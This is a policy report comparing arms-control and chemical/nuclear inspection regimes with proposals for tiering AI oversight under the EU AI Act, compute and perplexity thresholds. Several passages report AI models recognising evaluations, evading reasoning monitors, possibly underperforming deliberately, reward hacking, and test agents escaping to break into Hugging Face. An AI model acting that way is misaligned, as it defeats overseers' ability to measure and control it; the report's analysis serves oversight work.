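Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, which address suspected violations, although they run only 21 percent of all mechanisms. They conclude that institutional credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries. That is plausible, but the figures count treaty provisions, not actual inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. Provisions that look strong in the data may therefore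 have little effect in the most important cases.

Institutional bodies also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data continuously, eight to nine times as often as parties that inspect each other. An organisation with many members can spread the cost of permanent equipment among them, while two states may find it simpler to exchange visits.

Both teams found 99 mechanisms, but Chennery and colleagues assign them to 31 agreements and Andersson Sundén and colleagues to 33. The percentages still agree closely. The difference suggests that deciding what counts as a separate agreement takes some judgement, and the teams had only two days to make these decisions.

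### The decline of verified agreements

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. This is some of the best evidence in the database against danger as the main explanation for when states agree to verification. States almost entirely stopped making new agreements to inspect nuclear and biological weapons around 2000, even though the weapons were still dangerous. Wan and colleagues attribute the drop to the end of a political period in which rivals felt both vulnerable and able to trust each other.

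The count of zero may be a little too low. In 2006 five Central Asian states signed a treaty that made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone and required them to accept international nuclear safeguards. A researcher could reasonably count this as verified compliance, or leave it out because the inspectors already existed.

Inspections can also continue without new agreements. Wan and colleagues write that verified compliance has been "dying for thirty years", but the older institutions still operate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Most of the world has joined a permanent inspection system for chemical weapons, so it has little need to negotiate another. The decline is much more serious for the treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had no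 permanent institution that could continue after they ended.

New START, the last of these, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections, data exchanges and notifications. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine but said it would respect the limits. In 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump rejected this and wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused, saying its arsenal was much smaller. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Each country can still watch the other by satellite, but neither has to declare its weapons or let inspectors count them.

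Nothing has replaced it. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) adds that no bilateral or trilateral negotiations had begun.

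None of the four highest-scoring agreements in the table still operates. START I expired in 2009, the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, New START has lapsed, and the Iran deal collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2018. The three lowest-scoring agreements are all still in force. Strong verification probably didn't cause the first four to end. Treaties that constrain powerful states give them more reason to leave, whereas the Seabed Treaty forbids something few governments wanted to do. But intensive verification clearly couldn't keep an agreement in force after a party had lost interest in it.

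### Whether strict verification keeps states away

A common worry is that strict verification will discourage states from joining an agreement. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in the ratification gap, the share of a treaty's signatories that have never ratified it. The gap is 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales, and 28 percent for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. They also give more recent United Nations figures, which are somewhat lower for both treaties.

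They found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms. Treaties with more mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps, and the researchers suggest that credible checks may build confidence. They think domestic politics is a more likely cause of failure to ratify. For example, the US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

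The slight advantage of stricter treaties may come from bilateral treaties, which contain 61 of the 99 mechanisms in the database. A bilateral treaty normally enters into force only after both states ratify it, so those in force have no gap. This would link more verification with smaller gaps even if inspections discouraged every government from ratifying. Counting mechanisms could also rank the Antarctic Treaty's right of access to any place at any time below several minor reporting procedures.

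Another team, Branchereau, Boekestein and Kelly, compared an index of strictness with the number of participating states and the percentage that ratified. The abstract in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme* (2026) for its June conference describes this method but reports no result. A simple correlation with the number of members would be misleading, since the strictest treaties in the database have two parties because the negotiators wanted two, not because inspection deterred other states.

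Neither method can detect states that strict verification deterred before there was a treaty to sign. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests should allow each year, so they settled for a ban that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors. A database of concluded agreements includes this treaty, with its light verification and wide membership, but not the stricter one that failed. The sprint's results therefore suggest that verification rarely stops a state from ratifying a treaty it has signed, but they don't show how often it stops negotiators from agreeing on a text. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* offers a better starting point for that question because its dataset covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect.

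Companies may react differently from states because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, a company can move to a country with laxer rules and an army can't. They cite Meta's decision to withhold a model from the European Union, and the dozens of firms that asked the EU in 2025 to delay the AI Act. Meta kept a product out of one market, and the other firms lobbied to change a law they expected to remain under, so neither is quite an example of a company leaving. A regulator should worry about relocation, but a developer that wants European customers can't move its offices to escape a rule that applies to every model sold in Europe.

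## Sorting AI systems by risk

Arms control negotiators could usually name what they wanted to limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, sorts chemicals into lists called schedules, and a listed chemical has the same properties wherever it is found. AI models are harder to sort. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in capability, and a developer can make a model more capable after a regulator has classified it. Laws therefore rely on indirect measures of risk.

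### Five measures of risk

| Measure | What it captures | Who can check it | When it becomes known | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The resources behind a model, a rough guide to capability | The developer; cloud providers in part | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Leave later training out of the count, or copy a stronger model's answers |
| Tested capability | What the model managed to do in tests | Anyone with enough access | After training, sometimes long after release | Test with little effort, or train the model to fail |
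| Intended use | The setting in which errors would do harm | Anyone who can read the product's documents | Before sale | Describe the use as something milder |
| Reach | How many people a fault could affect | The developer and its distributors | After release | Sell through intermediaries that hold the customer lists |
| Developer's size | Ability to bear the cost of oversight | Accountants and tax authorities | Yearly | Put the model in a small subsidiary |

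The main advantage of sorting AI systems by compute is that a regulator can learn roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, because the developer has to reserve chips in advance. Tested capability is much closer to what the regulator cares about, but it can't be measured until the model exists.

Sorting by intended use works well for narrow products. Software that screens job applicants can damage many careers even if its model is too small to reach a compute threshold. But a general-purpose model has no single use to classify, since one customer may ask it for poems and another for help attacking a network.

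Reach is a reasonable guide to the harm from ordinary faults, but it doesn't account for models that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested when they escaped, and had no customers. Company size is the poorest guide to danger, because a small company can build a dangerous model, but it is the easiest of the five criteria for an outsider to check.

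### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses all five measures to some extent. For most AI products, the risk class depends on intended use. The Act bans a few uses, including social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases.

High-risk systems come in two groups. The first is sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants, marking exams, judging who can get credit and keeping the electricity supply safe. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts and many medical devices. Chatbots and deepfakes have a lighter duty, which is to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content. Most other AI, such as spam filters, has almost no duties under the Act.

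In seven of the annex's eight high-risk areas, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) assesses its own product without outside inspection. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider may do this only if it has fully applied the EU's technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has approved for such work. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment required by the law covering that product, which usually involves a notified body too.

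Who checks an AI system depends more on older product law than on how dangerous the system is. For example, a company can approve its own AI for protecting a power grid, while an outside body examines the AI in a lift.

Providers also do much of the sorting. A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider decides whether this exemption applies, and must record its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

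In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, for which many of the technical standards weren't ready.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the annex | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
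| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

General-purpose models have a separate scheme. Their developers must keep technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

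A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 operations, including any training after the initial phase. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using test results, reach and other criteria. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

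The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. It can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, the EU combines self-assessment with a right to inspect deeply. But general-purpose models are usually placed in the strict class based on a compute threshold, which is becoming less useful.

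### Why training compute is weakening

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had generally been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user backslashN pointed out that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company hasn't simply left out the later stages of training. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the largest Claude models may have used more, since theLessWrong discussion concerned a claim about "most" models.

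Some frontier models fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of them, though Anthropic said that its models often used considerably less than 10^26 operations.

Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, reduces the computing needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. The true rate is uncertain, but even a threefold yearly gain would bring it below the threshold in just over two years.

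A regulator could keep up for a while by lowering the threshold every year. At sixfold a year, the EU's threshold would have to fall from 10^25 to 10^23 in a little over two and a half years. The Commission's guidelines already use 10^23 as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose, so the stricter class would by then include nearly every model in the lighter one.

Training compute is still worth recording. Nesov argued that a model as strong as Anthropic's best might need around 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. If so, a large training run remains a good reason to examine a system closely. However, a small training run is no longer a good reason to exempt a system from scrutiny.

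### Perplexity as a replacement

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that takes better training methods into account. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out the case for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

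log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Researchers also call this number the loss. A perfect predictor would score zero. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of roughly 50 percent, but doesn't know what they will be.

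Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they reach a defined milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Regulators could also use perplexity to assign models to tiers. They would have the figure before a model was finished, because it is available at the end of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers have tracked perplexity since GPT-2, while ordinary tests become useless once every model passes them. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

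But an outsider would struggle to check it. OpenAI calculates its figures on its own internal code, which it is unlikely to publish or give to a rival. Other developers use different test sets, and their models divide text into different tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.125, a larger difference than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem. The results would still depend on the choice of text, and a public test set could leak into the training data and make a model look better than it is.

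Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives them in slightly more detail. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

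| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A stricter tier that began at a loss of 0.89 would have included GPT-4.5 and left out o3, the most capable of the four. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, since their losses are almost identical but their scores are 130, 133 and 140. thezvi adds that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later training.

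Kaplan also thinks that developers would game a limit on loss. They could stop pretraining just short of the limit and make up the difference with reinforcement learning. This might make models less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developers didn't want. As evidence that larger pretrained models behave better, Kaplan cites Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which fall from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because, as Kaplan acknowledges, the larger models may also be better at noticing when someone is testing them.

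The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and wanted to combine it with other measurements. Kaplan's figures show that a limit based on loss alone wouldn't work, but Pachocki didn't propose one. Kaplan argues that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capabilities but not its maximum. This suggests that a regulator could move a model to a stricter tier because its loss is low, but shouldn't use a high loss as a reason to leave it in a lighter one.

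Pachocki mentions another difficulty in choosing the limits. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach the minimum, smaller drops in loss will bring larger gains in capability. If a regulator spaced its tiers evenly by loss, the last tiers would cover the largest gains.

### Capability tests and models that recognise them

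For measuring capability, Kaplan prefers an index of test results from finished models. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who put models and tests on one scale. In their approach, a model's expected score on a test is

score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because tests overlap in the models they cover, Ho and colleagues can compare two models that never took the same test. This suits a law that has to last for years. But a single index could hide a dangerous specialist, such as a model that is mediocre at most things and excellent at designing pathogens, so a regulator would also need tests for particular dangers.

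Test results can be too imprecise to decide a borderline case. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If a law set the threshold at 24 hours, the test couldn't show whether the model was above or below it. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could measure its upper limit. The title of a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, indicates that the problem has continued with newer models.

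The UK's AI Security Institute found that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changed both their measured capability and the apparent speed of progress (*More compute, more capability*). A developer that wanted a lighter tier could therefore test its model with little computing power. A law that uses test results has to specify how much computing power to use as well as which test to run.

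A more serious weakness appears when a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report published with the model in November 2026, records more signs of this evaluation awareness than in earlier models. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to increase and the main current methods of auditing a model's behaviour to get worse.

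How much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results depends on the kind of test. Some tests measure what a model will do, such as whether it will lie to finish a task. A model that recognises such a test can behave well until it ends. Other tests measure what a model can do, and awareness distorts their results only if the model deliberately does badly. A model that designs a working cyberattack in a test clearly has the ability, but one that fails may lack the ability or be hiding it.

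Suppose a behavioural test catches 80 percent of dangerous models that don't recognise it as a test and 20 percent of those that do. The test would catch 74 percent of dangerous models if one in ten recognised it, but 50 percent if half did. The regulator would see only that a larger share of models passed, which would also happen if models were becoming safer.

Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test, but a model may recognize one without writing that down. The visible signs therefore give only a minimum count. According to IT之家, Kaplan admitted that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. Testers can make recognition harder by copying real work closely, or can retrain the model on the dangerous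 task to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Both methods need much more than a public interface, because realistic tests require records of how people actually use the model and retraining requires access to the model itself.

### The circularity problem

The best evidence for assigning a system to a tier may be available only through inspections that its current tier doesn't allow. Suppose a developer says that its model is harmless and belongs in the self-reporting tier. Inspectors could check this claim by examining training records and retraining the model, but they have that access only in the strict tier.

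The EU's rules have a version of this problem. The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model is already classified as posing systemic risk. It can also evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, when documents aren't enough to tell. That power should cover a developer that failed to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold. In practice, though, the Office needs some reason to suspect the developer, and it will have little if nobody outside the company has seen the model.

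Public incidents can reveal a mistake, but only late and unreliably, and they may not even lead to a formal report. For example, California decided that the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Voluntary access is only a partial solution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could tell readers where the redactions affected its conclusions. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so giving inspectors access doesn't guarantee a clear classification.

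### Three remedies

Every developer could be given minimum duties, such as keeping training records and answering a regulator's questions. The EU does this for general-purpose models. Developers could also publish a few standard figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Such duties cost little and leave a record that an inspector can later compare with the facts, but by themselves they won't catch a developer that lies.

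Another remedy is to put a system in the stricter tier by default and let the developer show that it belongs in a lower one. The EU does this for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Because the developer holds the evidence, the default gives a company with a harmless model a reason to reveal what it knows. But it is expensive for small developers, which may find it harder to prove that a model is safe than to comply. Regulators also need an easily applied measure to decide which systems start in the stricter tier, because applying the default to every AI product would bring back the uniform heavy inspection that tiering is meant to avoid.

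Regulators could initially sort AI systems by developer instead of by model, since outsiders can easily tell which companies are major developers. In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended that licensed independent organisations continuously assess all major developers of advanced AI, with sufficient access to their models, and give regulators unredacted findings (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state legislature hasn't adopted this. An inspector who already has access to a developer can examine each new model and decide how much more attention it needs. Sorting by developer would miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model, so it needs a further check.

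Random checks can deter companies from placing their AI systems in too light a tier. Suppose 200 companies have placed their own systems in a lighter tier, and a company saves €1 million by doing so wrongly. A regulator checks 10 of the companies at random each year, and each check detects a misclassification 80 percent of the time. A company that has misclassified its system then has a 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent, chance of being caught each year. By the deterrence condition for inspection games, the penalty must exceed €24 million.

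The EU's maximum fine for misclassifying a high-risk system to avoid the duties that come with that label is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. Only a company with more than €800 million in turnover could face a fine above €24 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €40 million would risk at most €1.2 million. The regulator would have to check more than half of such companies every year to deter them. An order to withdraw the product would add to the loss, so fewer checks would be enough. Even so, random checks at a realistic rate are probably better at showing a regulator how often companies misclassify their systems than at deterring small companies from doing it.

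A regulator can put the few frontier developers in the strict tier by default and examine every important model. The thousands of companies that build narrower products can afford to meet a minimum record-keeping duty, and the regulator can use random checks to test whether their records are true.

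## How chemical and nuclear inspectors set the depth and frequency of visits

Chemical and nuclear inspectors have long checked a few sites closely and many others more lightly. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts plants by which chemicals they handle and how much. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its checks around how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into a bomb. Both systems also allow a special kind of inspection for suspected cheating, but inspectors have hardly ever carried one out.

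### Four classes of chemical plant

The Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses, so it sorts the chemicals that most need monitoring into three schedules. The criteria appear in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors. Schedule 1 contains poisons with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that have some legitimate uses but that industry doesn't make in bulk, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

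A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. According to UK government guidance (2016), these plants matter because they are versatile enough to make other chemicals.

The treaty's Verification Annex, which the OPCW publishes, sets different rules for each class.

| Class | Amount a site must declare | Amount that opens it to inspection | Notice | Longest visit | Yearly limit on visits |
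|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount at a state's main production site or its one extra defence site; over 100 g at other sites | The same | 72 hours for the first visit, then 24 | Depends on an agreement for each site | No fixed number; depends on risk |
| Schedule 2 | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 per site |
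| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 per site, and a national limit |
| Other facilities | Over 200 tonnes in all, or over 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 per site, and the same national limit |

The 72-hour figure comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections*, which applies the treaty to American plants. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Its Schedule 3 and other facilities can together receive three visits a year plus 5 percent of the number of declared sites in those two classes, up to a maximum of 20 visits.

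### One factory under the rules

A hypothetical factory makes thiodiglycol for ink. In 2027 it makes 800 kg, which is below the 1-tonne threshold, so it declares nothing. In 2028 it makes 4 tonnes and has to declare its location, activities, capacity and output, but it faces no routine inspection. For 2029 it plans to make 12 tonnes. It must declare the plan at least 60 days before the year begins, and the plan alone makes the factory subject to routine inspection.

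On their first visit, inspectors assess the site's risk. They consider how toxic its chemicals are, how much it stores, how much it could make and how easily it could switch to weapons. The assessment guides how often they return, up to two visits a year. They read production records and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. If output falls to half a tonne in 2030, the factory stays open to inspection until the end of 2032, because the rule covers any site that exceeded the threshold in the previous three calendar years.

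If the factory made 150 tonnes of phosgene a year instead, its owner would only have to file declarations. At 250 tonnes it could also be inspected, but inspectors would stay for a day at most and could read its records only with the host state's agreement. A computer would pick the site at random, giving weight to geographical balance and to what the OPCW knows about each plant. In a country with 100 declared sites in the two lightest classes, inspectors could make up to eight visits a year. If all 100 sites were large enough to inspect and equally likely to be picked, the factory could expect a visit about once every twelve years.

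Separate thresholds for declaration and inspection are sensible. Sites between the two thresholds in effect form a self-reporting tier, and the OPCW learns that they exist before they grow large enough to inspect.

The limits on visits are harder to defend. The operator of a Schedule 2 plant that has had two inspections by June knows that no routine visit will follow until January. Any fixed quota has this weakness. The national limit also favours countries with large chemical industries. Inspectors may visit 4 sites a year in a country that has declared 20, or 20 percent, but only 20 in a country that has declared 1,000, or 2 percent.

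The lightest classes can still account for most visits because they contain so many plants. India's National Authority for the CWC counted 383 inspections up to June 2024, apparently 15 at Schedule 1 sites, 100 at Schedule 2, 51 at Schedule 3 and 217 at other facilities. But if every visit lasted as long as the rules allow, the 100 Schedule 2 inspections would take 9,600 hours, while the 268 at Schedule 3 and other facilities would take only 6,432.

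*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that the treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on one of the treaty's lists, called schedules. The schedules only determine where routine inspectors go. A government that invents a new nerve agent is still bound by the ban, though it may escape routine inspection.

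### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

Nuclear inspectors measure material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA sets a significant quantity at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

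The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate assumes the state has already built the factories and tested the other components. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's principle that inspectors should aim to detect a theft or diversion in about the time conversion would take. The agency's traditional timeliness goals loosely follow this principle.

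| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A store holding two significant quantities of nuclear material could supply about two bombs, but how often inspectors would check it depends on the material. They would check 16 kg of plutonium twelve times a year if it is in unused fuel and four times a year if it is in spent fuel. They would check low-enriched uranium containing 150 kg of uranium-235 once a year.

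The goals are weakest for the most dangerous material. If a state took plutonium metal just after a monthly check, it could finish making bomb parts within ten days, almost three weeks before the next check. Cameras and seals can reduce this gap. The quantities are also set high, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

Inspectors vary how thorough a check is as well as when it happens. They might count every fuel assembly and measure enough of them to have a 50 percent chance of noticing a serious discrepancy. The IAEA sets both the frequency and the intensity of inspections to reach a target probability of detection, much as the deterrence condition for inspection games would suggest.

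### The Additional Protocol and the state-level approach

This accounting works only for material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they routinely visited. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* reported that Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, proposed using special inspections and setting up an office to collect intelligence from governments.

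In 1997 the agency's board approved a broader remedy, the voluntary Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already working at a nuclear site and want to see another building there. They can also wipe surfaces to test for traces of undeclared material. According to the IAEA, 136 states had a protocol in force by the early 2020s, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

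States that are more open can face fewer routine checks. If the IAEA concludes that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may accept longer detection times there, since a state without secret facilities would probably need longer to make a bomb. Hiroshima for Peace reports that 69 states were under these "integrated safeguards" at the end of 2021.

Under the state-level approach, which Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat as the next stage in the system's development, analysts work out how a particular country could obtain material for a bomb, for example by diverting spent fuel or building a secret enrichment plant. The agency then concentrates on the most important routes, so two identical reactors in different countries may receive different numbers of visits.

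In the early 2010s, Russia and several other governments objected that tailoring inspections to each state would let the IAEA treat states unequally on the basis of political judgements and foreign intelligence. The IAEA replied that it used the same method and objective factors for every state. The objection has some merit, because analysts must judge which routes are plausible and the IAEA keeps its yearly plan for each state internal. But giving every country the same number of visits per reactor would waste effort on states that have no practical way to use the fuel in a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty creates a much larger inequality, since it requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

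### Challenge inspections and managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, including undeclared sites. The requesting state must identify the site and provide the information behind its suspicion. The host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

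The host can still delay. The OPCW must warn it at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, and at an undeclared site it then has up to 108 hours to let them inside. In the worst case, this adds up to five days, the same as the notice for a routine visit to a Schedule 3 plant. In the meantime, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing lorries, but they can't check people or private cars. The inspection may last 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

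The suspect site may be a military base or a company laboratory, so the host can protect unrelated secrets through managed access. It may cover equipment, switch off computers, and admit only individual inspectors to certain rooms. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains a listed chemical or its breakdown products. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is irrelevant to the accusation.

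Another option is to let inspectors choose a limited number of buildings. If they pick 10 out of 50 at random and only one contains illegal work, they have a 20 percent chance of choosing it. If five do, their chance of choosing at least one rises to 69 percent. Random selection is therefore much more likely to expose a large programme than a small one.

Britain tested these methods at its own government sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports the conclusion that hosts could give inspectors some form of access to even the most sensitive building. Hosts who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspicious. But these were exercises, and a government hiding a weapon would have much more reason to abuse the rules.

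### Why states don't ask for challenge inspections

According to the OPCW, its inspectors had made 4,891 routine visits to industry by October 2025, but no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. Tucker notes that the United States had nonetheless repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States. He thought that political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory inspection would affect whether a state made a request.

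An accuser also faces poor odds. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that a site hides a violation, and inspectors would find a real violation there 40 percent of the time. The accuser then has only a 32 percent chance of getting proof. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can present the result as an acquittal.

Syria gave other states much stronger reasons to request a challenge inspection. It joined the treaty in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals. New reports of chemical attacks followed in 2014, along with doubts about whether Syria's declaration was complete. Trapp writes that states seem to have considered a challenge inspection too risky politically, and that a failed one could have damaged the procedure. The OPCW instead set up missions with Syria's consent. Member states hadn't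 negotiated the rules for these missions, which made it easier to accuse the missions of bias.

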